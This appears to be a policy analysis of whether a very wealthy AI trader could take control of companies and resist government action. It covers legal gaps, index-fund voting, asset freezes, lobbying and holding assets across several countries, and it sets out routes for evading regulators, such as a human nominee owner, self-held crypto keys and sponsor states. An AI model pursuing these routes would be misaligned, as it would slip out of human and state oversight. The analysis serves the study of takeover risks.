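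Antitrust law would therefore do little to stop our investor from owning a chip maker, a utility, a bank and farms, because they hardly compete with one another. The authorities could object if the utility might withhold power from a rival chip factory. But no American antitrust rule limits how much of the economy one person may own, so someone could buy the third-largest company in each of 50 industries without breaking competition law. This is probably the biggest legal gap for anyone worried about a very rich AI or its principal.

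### Banks, power, broadcasting and defence

Some industries have their own rules about who may own a company, and these depend much less on competition.

Banking has the strictest ownership rules. A company that controls an American bank becomes a bank holding company, supervised by the Federal Reserve, and generally may not also control businesses unrelated to finance. Holding 25% of the votes normally counts as control, though the Federal Reserve can find control at lower levels. So a company that owned the chip maker and the utility could not also buy an ordinary bank. It could apply to own an industrial bank, a less common type that commercial companies may own.

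The ban applies to companies, so one person can own both a bank and a factory. Regulators would still examine that person's finances, experience and character. An AI seeking all four assets would therefore do best with a single human owner who held the bank in their own name, but the AI would then depend heavily on that person.

A buyer of a power utility usually needs approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and from the states the utility serves. In May 2024, a Canadian pension manager and Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm that BlackRock was about to acquire, agreed to buy the owner of Minnesota Power, a medium-sized utility, for $6.2 billion, including debt. A state judge recommended refusing the sale, and the state's regulators approved it only in October 2025, 17 months after the agreement, when the buyers had promised more to customers. The regulators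 still set the prices the utility charges.

The Federal Communications Commission must approve any transfer of control over a broadcast station's licence, and foreigners need its permission to own more than 25% of a licence holder's parent company. A defence contractor that does classified work must be run by people with security clearances. Its owners must also have clearances or agree to go without access to classified information. If the owner is foreign, the government may require a board of approved American citizens who keep the owner out of some decisions.

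Farmland is easy to buy in the sense that it has thousands of separate sellers and no board that could resist a purchase. At the 2025 average of $4,350 an acre, $100 billion would buy about 23 million acres, or 2.6% of American farmland. But only a small fraction of the country's farmland comes up for sale each year, so buying that much would take many years or drive up the price. Iowa and several other Midwestern states also bar many companies from owning farms, and about half of all states restrict foreign buyers.

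| What the investor wants | Who could refuse | How much money helps |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | its directors, or a founder with extra votes | a lot, unless a founder refuses to sell |
| Power utility | federal and state energy regulators | somewhat, since the buyer can offer lower bills |
| Bank | bank regulators | little, if the buyer is a company with other kinds of business |
| Farmland | each seller, and some states | a lot, though prices would rise |

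### Foreign buyers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases that could threaten national security. It covers controlling stakes, some smaller stakes in sensitive businesses, and land near certain military sites. The president can block a deal it reviews. In March 2018, President Trump stopped Broadcom, a chip company then based in Singapore, from pursuing a hostile $117 billion bid for Qualcomm before Qualcomm's shareholders voted. Broadcom was about to move its headquarters to the United States, which would have weakened the case for treating it as foreign.

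The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) asks which people or governments control a buyer. If an American citizen owned a company and let an AI make all its decisions, CFIUS would normally have no power to review the company's purchases, no matter who built the AI.

Britain's law is broader and also covers British buyers. Since 2022, buyers have needed approval before taking more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI, energy and advanced materials. A British minister could therefore block our investor's purchase of a chip company on security grounds without showing that the investor was foreign or that the purchase would reduce competition. Most other European countries also screen foreign investment.

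### Owning a fifth of everything

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the largest managers of index funds, are the closest real example of lawful ownership across a whole economy. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026) estimated their combined stake at 15–16% of the S&P 500, while Goswami (2025), in *Activist investors are losing the Big Three*, put it at roughly 20% of the US stock market.

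Index funds' share of the votes cast is larger than their share of the stock because many other shareholders don't vote. The Harvard forum cited a study in which 71% of retail shareholders and 9% of institutional ones did not vote. At those rates, if retail investors own 30% of a company, only about 72% of its shares are voted, so a 20% stake has about 28% of the votes cast. The law professor Lucian Bebchuk gave a similar estimate of 25% in Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management*.

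BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street seldom vote against management. In 2025, they backed 98.7% of management's resolutions at large and mid-sized American companies and 7.5% of shareholders' resolutions, according to *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (Stewart, 2026). Vanguard supported 8.6% of dissidents seeking board seats, State Street 11% and BlackRock 14%, according to Goswami.

In *Mirror Voting*, Hu, Bishop and Partnoy (2026) tested how much index funds' votes had mattered by recalculating the results of 644,954 shareholder votes held between 2005 and 2025. Only 12 results changed when they assumed that index funds had split their votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders (for example, 60% in favour if 60% of the others were in favour).

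If the index funds had instead not voted, about 2,000 results would have changed, and one meeting in ten would have had too few votes to be valid. The majority among the votes cast is the same whether the funds copy the other voters or don't vote, so the extra changes must come from rules that also count unvoted shares, such as a requirement for approval from half of all shares.

Index funds may have more power than the 12 changes suggest, because managers might withdraw a plan they expect to lose, and the funds exert much of their influence in private meetings. The 12 votes also tended to be contentious, and those are the votes an ambitious owner would care about. Still, the result is good evidence that the funds have rarely imposed a decision that other shareholders opposed.

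The most famous exception was at ExxonMobil in May 2021, when Engine No. 1, a hedge fund with about 0.02% of the shares, won three of the twelve board seats. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street all backed some of its candidates (Prentice and Kerber, 2026, *US SEC will not pursue charges against climate group*). A trader with a persuasive argument might therefore gain more influence from other shareholders' votes than from its own. But three seats out of twelve do not amount to control, and the voting figures since then suggest that winning such support has become harder.

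### Do shared owners weaken competition?

Common ownership means that the same investors hold stakes in competing companies. Suppose a fare cut would earn one airline $10 million and cost its rival $15 million. An airline that cared only about its own profit would make the cut. If its managers valued each dollar of the rival's profit as much as *κ* dollars of their own, they would make the cut only if 10 − 15*κ* were above zero, which means *κ* below two thirds. Common ownership might raise *κ* above that level, and fares would then stay high without any agreement between the airlines.

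José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu reported in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) that common ownership had raised American air fares by 3–7%. In a 2022 paper, Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone found that the link with fares came from the airlines' market shares, which form part of the usual measure of common ownership, and not from who owned the airlines.

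The theory does not settle the matter either. *Characteristics Design* (2026) notes that companies with common owners can soften competition by making their products more different instead of producing less, so common ownership could raise or lower output and welfare. It is also unclear how *κ* would rise in practice, since airline managers mostly own shares in their own airline and index fund staff seldom discuss fares with them.

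A trader who owned 40% of each airline could raise *κ* much more simply, by telling both boards what it wanted. Section 7 would then apply. The weak evidence about index funds therefore offers little reassurance about an owner who gave orders, at least within a single industry.

### *Texas v. BlackRock*

A Texas lawsuit is testing how much influence large shareholders may legally exert over the companies they invest in. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the three firms had used their stakes in competing coal companies to make them produce less coal. Two more states joined later. The states asked for damages and for court orders that could require the firms to sell shares.

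In August 2025, the judge let most of the case go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025). The states had listed dozens of examples of the firms' conduct, such as joining climate groups and voting against coal companies' directors. The judge ruled that these, if true, could break section 7, and that the three firms could not yet rely on its exemption for passive investors, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. He also found enough circumstantial evidence of an agreement between the firms for that claim to continue, but he did not decide whether any of the allegations were true.

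Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. The $29.5 million it agreed to pay is trivial for a firm of its size, but it also promised to stay passive for five years, which means not pressing companies to cut carbon emissions or threatening to sell their shares to influence them. BlackRock and State Street continued to fight the case, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026). Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc* describes how they asked the judge that spring to dismiss much of the remaining case, arguing that people who bought electricity were too far removed from the coal market.

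The case suggests that directing competing companies through minority stakes carries a serious legal risk. It would be much less useful against an owner who directed companies that don't compete with each other, such as one coal company, one railway and one bank.

### Why wide ownership has not become decisive power

Index fund managers hold most of their shares for clients, who can take their money elsewhere. As John Kelly, a BlackRock executive, said at a Texas conference in September 2026, "It's our clients' money, right?" (Bernd, 2026, *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid*). Texas had blacklisted the firm over its environmental policies, and Bernd describes BlackRock's long campaign to regain the favour of the state's leaders, including a $30 million gift for training electricians.

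The managers also earn very little from using their votes well. Suppose an index fund charges clients 0.03% of their assets a year and owns 10% of a company. If its staff spent months helping to raise the company's value by $1 billion, clients would gain $100 million and the manager would collect an extra $30,000 a year. An investor that owned the same 10% with its own money would keep the $100 million.

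Staying passive also spares large fund managers a lot of regulation. In October 2026, the SEC brought no charges over the Exxon vote but warned that a manager that joins an organised campaign to replace directors could lose the right to file the short ownership form (Almazora, 2026, *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign*). When the SEC tightened its guidance on the same form in February 2025, BlackRock and Vanguard temporarily held fewer meetings with companies. Similarly, Vanguard agreed with a federal bank regulator in December 2024 to stay out of banks' decisions in return for being allowed to own more than 10% of a bank.

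Their votes are also becoming less concentrated. Vanguard lets investors choose a voting policy in funds that hold more than half of its roughly $6 trillion in US share index assets (ThinkAdvisor, 2025). However, fewer than 5% of the retail accounts BlackRock invited to a similar scheme had signed up, according to Hu and colleagues. In January 2026, Vanguard finished dividing its funds between two advisers that vote separately. It then filed over a thousand reports to show that the parent company no longer counted as the owner of the shares those funds hold, according to *New Considerations for Reporting Beneficial Ownership by The Vanguard Group* (Mueller, Ising and colleagues, 2026).

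Jan van Eck, who runs a rival fund company, said in a post reproduced by Markets Media that Vanguard had to split "to overcome ownership limits". Jeff DeMaso, who writes a newsletter about Vanguard, told ThinkAdvisor (2025) that splitting would not let Vanguard avoid the limits. If van Eck were right, a trader might try splitting too, but it would have to give up central control of the votes, which would have been its reason for wanting the shares.

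Most of these restraints would not apply to a trader investing its own money. It would have no clients to lose, it would keep all its gains from better management, and it could file the longer form and openly seek control. It could also sell a company's shares or threaten to, whereas an index fund has to hold whatever is in the index.

An AI trader would have to buy shares with its own money, whereas index managers invest their clients' money. A fifth of all US listed shares would cost almost $14 trillion before any premium, about 15 times the largest private fortune. Index managers reached that size only because millions of clients trusted them to follow an index cheaply, and many would leave a fund that used their savings to pursue power. A trader with $100 billion would be more dangerous if it bought large stakes in a few important companies. With 51% of one chip maker, it could appoint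 the directors and decide where the chips went, a power BlackRock has never had over any of the thousands of companies in its index funds.

An AI might also influence votes without owning shares. Investors have long paid advisers such as ISS and Glass Lewis to recommend how to vote, and in 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business replaced them with its own AI system for its American votes. Hu and colleagues calculated that the results of thousands of votes would have changed if index funds had always followed one of these advisers. If the largest managers all relied on copies of one AI model, its judgments could affect most big American companies at once. Staff could overrule it and clients could object, but only if they noticed that something was wrong with its advice.

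## Whether a government could halt the trader or be bought by it

A government can halt someone's trading within hours. Seizing companies that the trader bought lawfully is slower and usually requires compensation, a foreign connection or proof of a crime. A rich trader can also spend money to persuade officials not to use these powers.

### Stopping the trading

US exchanges halt all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. They halted trading for 15 minutes four times in March 2020. The SEC can suspend trading in a single company's stock for up to ten business days, or in all stocks for up to 90 days unless the president objects.

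In an emergency, which by law includes a threatened corner, the CFTC can order a futures exchange to raise margins, cap positions or stop trading. It has rarely done so, partly because exchanges often act first, as they did with silver and nickel. In March 1979, the CFTC ordered the Chicago Board of Trade to stop trading an expiring wheat contract because a few traders held most of it. The exchange sued, and a judge let trading continue. An appeals court later ruled that the judge should not have interfered, but by then the contract had expired.

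A halt is most dangerous for a trader with debts, who still owes interest and margin while unable to sell. A trader without debts would lose little and keep its shareholder votes.

### Taking what the trader owns

Regulators can ask a court to freeze an account before they know who owns it. In February 2013, someone bought options on the food company Heinz the day before its takeover was announced. The day after the announcement, the SEC got a court to freeze the Swiss account used for the trades, although it could not yet name the owner. A freeze would work just as well against an AI trading in someone else's name, but the judge would need evidence of lawbreaking.

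Under a 1977 law, the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and immediately block property without going to court. The owner keeps legal title but cannot sell the property or, if it is stock, vote the shares. This power covers property in which a foreigner has an interest, so it would mostly not apply to an American trader with no foreign partners.

The United States used sanctions to remove a controlling owner in 2018. That April, it sanctioned the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska and companies he controlled, including the aluminium producer Rusal. Rusal's shares lost half their value in a day. But the price of aluminium rose by about 30% in two weeks, and the Treasury gave Rusal's customers more time to find other suppliers. It lifted the sanctions on Rusal in January 2019, after Deripaska cut his stake in its parent company from about 70% to under 45%.

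Governments can also use forfeiture to permanently take property connected with a crime, but the process can take years. In 2016, US prosecutors began suing for more than $1 billion of assets allegedly bought with money stolen from 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund, and they reached the largest settlement in October 2019.

A government can take control of a company that has broken no law. In April 2025, the British Parliament met on a Saturday and passed a law that day letting ministers run British Steel's main works, although its Chinese owner kept the shares. American presidents have less freedom to do this. Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike, but within two months the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

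| Power | How fast it can work | What it requires | What the trader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | seconds to hours | a sharp fall or a regulator's order | all its assets and votes |
| CFTC emergency order | about a day | an emergency in a futures market | its money and physical goods |
| Court freeze | a day or two | evidence of lawbreaking | legal title |
| Sanctions | immediately | a foreign threat, under the main US law | legal title |
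| Forfeiture | months to years | a link to a crime | whatever has no link to the crime |
| Nationalisation | a day to several years | usually a new law and compensation | the compensation |

The US government would find it hard to take control of companies away from a trader who obeyed the law, except by nationalising them. The Constitution requires fair compensation for property the government takes, so the trader could use the money from one nationalised company to buy another. Congress could limit how much one person may own, but it would have to pass a law first.

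### The freeze of Russia's reserves

Russia's central bank had about $640 billion in reserves when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Four days later, the United States, the EU and several allies barred dealings with the bank. They froze about $300 billion, nearly half of its reserves. That sum is about a third of today's largest private fortune.

About €210 billion of the frozen money was in the EU, most of it at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. Britain, Japan, Canada and Switzerland held much of the rest, and the United States held only about $5 billion. Russia could still use roughly $130 billion in gold, which was in its own vaults, and about $100 billion in Chinese yuan.

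Russia had prepared for American sanctions by cutting the dollar's share of its reserves from more than 40% in early 2018 to about 11% at the start of 2022, but it had put about a third of its reserves in euros. An AI might have planned better, but it would still have few places to put hundreds of billions of dollars, because most large, liquid markets are in the countries that joined the freeze.

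Russia survived the freezing of its foreign reserves in 2022 because it still had taxes, an army and oil to sell. That year, it earned about $230 billion more from abroad than it spent there. A trader has no such income, and would probably earn its profits in the same markets where governments had just frozen its assets.

This is strong evidence that financial wealth cannot withstand a determined coalition of rich states, but weaker evidence that such a coalition would form against a lawful trader. The invasion gave governments an obvious reason to act together on a particular day, and a growing fortune might never give them one.

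Governments have also been much slower to take assets than to freeze them. In December 2025, EU leaders failed to agree on using frozen Russian assets to fund a loan to Ukraine, partly because Belgium feared having to repay Russia if it sued. But a freeze might be enough to stop a trader, since an owner who cannot sell or vote their shares has little power over a company.

### What the Bank of England is preparing for

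The Bank of England spent much of 2026 studying what AI agents might do to financial markets. Its main concern is that many agents could together cause a crash, which is a different danger from one trader slowly becoming too rich.

In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum in June, Breeden (2026) doubted that people could approve every action AI agents take. She said kill switches that limit or stop trading across a whole market could be explored in case faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but she did not propose them. She also asked whether developers could build public policy aims into the agents' objectives. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, called the speech a potential shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

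Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in 2024 that trading agents might collude in ways that evade detection, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* He returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech listed in the Bank's *Speeches* as "Principals and Agents". *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that Hall thought autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, meaning other traders' willingness to buy and sell. A kill switch would do little about collusion in calm markets, where agents could quietly share profits without causing a crash.

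The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that recent incidents show how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. It links these problems mainly to cyber attacks, operational failures and firms' dependence on the same technology. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the committee thought agents could cause trouble even if each one worked as intended. In an October survey, 46% of financial firms used agents that could act within set limits, but only 2% gave any agent broad autonomy.

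The Bank is also running simulations with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), agents based on language models manage portfolios in an artificial market. The researchers want to learn what makes the agents trade alike, whether this worsens a crisis and which interventions help. Breeden told Parliament in April that testing would focus on herding that could amplify selloffs (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*).

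None of this work directly addresses a slow gain of power. A trader that made 30% a year for 20 years would turn $1 billion into $190 billion, and might never trigger a safeguard designed for crashes. Another issue raised in the November report may be more useful here. Business Quarter writes that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Brokers' customer files generally do not record this now.

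### What AI money bought in the 2026 elections

The AI industry tried to influence the November 2026 US midterms, mostly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, wanted lighter regulation. It and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

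In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written for the AI policy publication Transformer, Hashim (2026) concluded that industry groups "fell flat" while groups favouring AI safety won big. Hashim thought Leading the Future had entered only one competitive race, for the Senate in South Carolina, which it lost. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) counted three competitive races and reported that Leading the Future lost them all.

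These defeats are weak evidence that money is powerless, because the industry was outspent. Pro-industry super PACs spent $27.9 million and their opponents spent $44.4 million, according to Gage's figures from official filings up to 6 November. Democrats also won by wide margins almost everywhere, and Hashim thought AI had decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures.

The best comparison comes from the Public First network, which wants stricter AI rules and received $40 million from Anthropic. The Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost, so a candidate's party seems to have mattered much more than the network's support.

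Leading the Future had done better earlier in the year, when it claimed primary victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, according to Fox News. This fits with research by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who in 2018 combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had almost no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. They found larger effects in some primaries and ballot campaigns, where voters cannot simply follow their party.

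A much richer donor could spend far more than the AI industry did. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises an article by the journalist Casey Newton, who wrote that Elon Musk spent nearly half a billion dollars on the midterms and got almost nothing in return. That was only about 0.06% of Musk's fortune. The 2024 federal election campaigns cost about $16 billion in total, and a $900 billion fortune could pay for them more than 50 times.

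But extra spending wins few votes. The economist Steven Levitt compared US House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so differences in their appeal would largely cancel out. In 1994, he estimated that an extra $100,000 won less than a third of a percentage point of the vote. Heavy spending can also attract attention a trader might not want. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that the industry's money had made AI a more visible issue for voters.

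### What lobbying buys

A trader that wanted to be left alone could lobby whoever was already in office and would not need to win elections. Kalla and Broockman tested whether donations help people get access to politicians, working with a political group that was seeking meetings with 191 members of Congress. When the group revealed that the attendees were donors, senior officials were three to four times more likely to meet them.

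What happens after the meeting is less clear. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In three quarters of cases, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to have the opposite of the expected effect. Lobbying on narrow questions can pay much better. One study of a 2004 tax break found that companies saved $220 for every dollar they spent lobbying for it, though they might have saved much of that without lobbying.

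The economist Karam Kang found a smaller effect in energy policy. Lobbying only slightly changed a policy's chance of becoming law, but the policies were worth so much that lobbying still earned an average return of more than 130%. A very rich trader could therefore gain a lot from a small change in a law's chances. Suppose a trader with $900 billion faces a 5% chance of a law that would cost it half its fortune. Removing that risk would be worth $22.5 billion, about five times all reported spending on federal lobbying in 2024.

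The trader would also have an advantage because it would only need existing policy to stay the same. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that whoever defended the existing policy usually won, while having more money made little difference. Newton pointed out that years of debate about social media after 2016 produced no meaningful regulation from Congress. This advantage is the best reason to think that a trader could keep its wealth without buying political influence.

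It doesn't protect the trader from powers officials already have, however, and Congress sometimes turns against an industry. Hashim expects a law in early 2027 with tough safety standards and mandatory testing for the most powerful AI models, though President Trump would have to sign it. Such a law might restrict the trader's model without limiting what its principal may own.

### When a government has reasons not to act

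Even a government with the power to stop a trader might decide that the drawbacks are too great. In April 2024, Congress passed a law to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold its American business. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump, who credited TikTok with helping him win young voters, repeatedly postponed enforcing it until a sale was agreed. TikTok had 170 million American users, and the delays gave it an extra year without any bribery.

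Allies may also protect a company. HSBC, a British bank, admitted in 2012 that it had failed to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through it. A later report by the Republican staff of a House committee found that British authorities had warned that charges could endanger the financial system, and that senior Justice Department officials had then overruled prosecutors who wanted to bring them. HSBC paid $1.9 billion and kept its American business.

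Governments would have similar worries about a large trader. Freezing its accounts would harm voters' pensions and, if it held many government bonds, might force sales that raised the government's borrowing costs. The Bank of England reported in November that hedge funds cutting their positions had contributed to a rise in French bond yields. A central bank can buy bonds to calm the market, but officials would have to weigh this certain cost against a danger from the trader that might never arise.

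Even so, if there were a 5% chance each year that a government turned against the trader, the chance of it happening within 20 years would be 64%. Musk spent more than $250 million helping Trump win in 2024 and then led a government cost-cutting programme. After they fell out in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to lose. The government's need for SpaceX's rockets protected the company more than Musk's donations did. A trader that owned only shares would have less to bargain with.

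### Assets in many countries

A trader could make itself harder to stop by spreading its wealth across countries. Suppose it had $90 billion in each of ten countries, and each country had an independent 60% chance of freezing the assets held there. The trader would expect to lose $540 billion, but the chance of losing everything would be only 0.6%. Governments influence one another, so their decisions wouldn't be independent, and a total loss would be more likely than that.

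The United States can often reach assets abroad because banks everywhere need access to dollars. In 2014, the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay $8.9 billion for moving money through the American financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Few foreign banks would risk a similar penalty for one customer. Cryptocurrency is harder to freeze if the trader holds its own private keys, and an AI could do this without relying on a human to hold them. But it would still need sellers willing to accept cryptocurrency for a factory or a controlling stake in a company.

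Another powerful state might protect the trader's assets. In September 2025, the Dutch government took powers over major decisions at Nexperia, a chip maker in the Netherlands with a Chinese owner. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which left carmakers short of chips, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. A trader with such a sponsor could resist a smaller country, but it would depend on the sponsor. The trader could also spread its assets across countries, but this would protect its money better than its control of companies, because a chip factory has to be in some country, and the government there can replace its managers.
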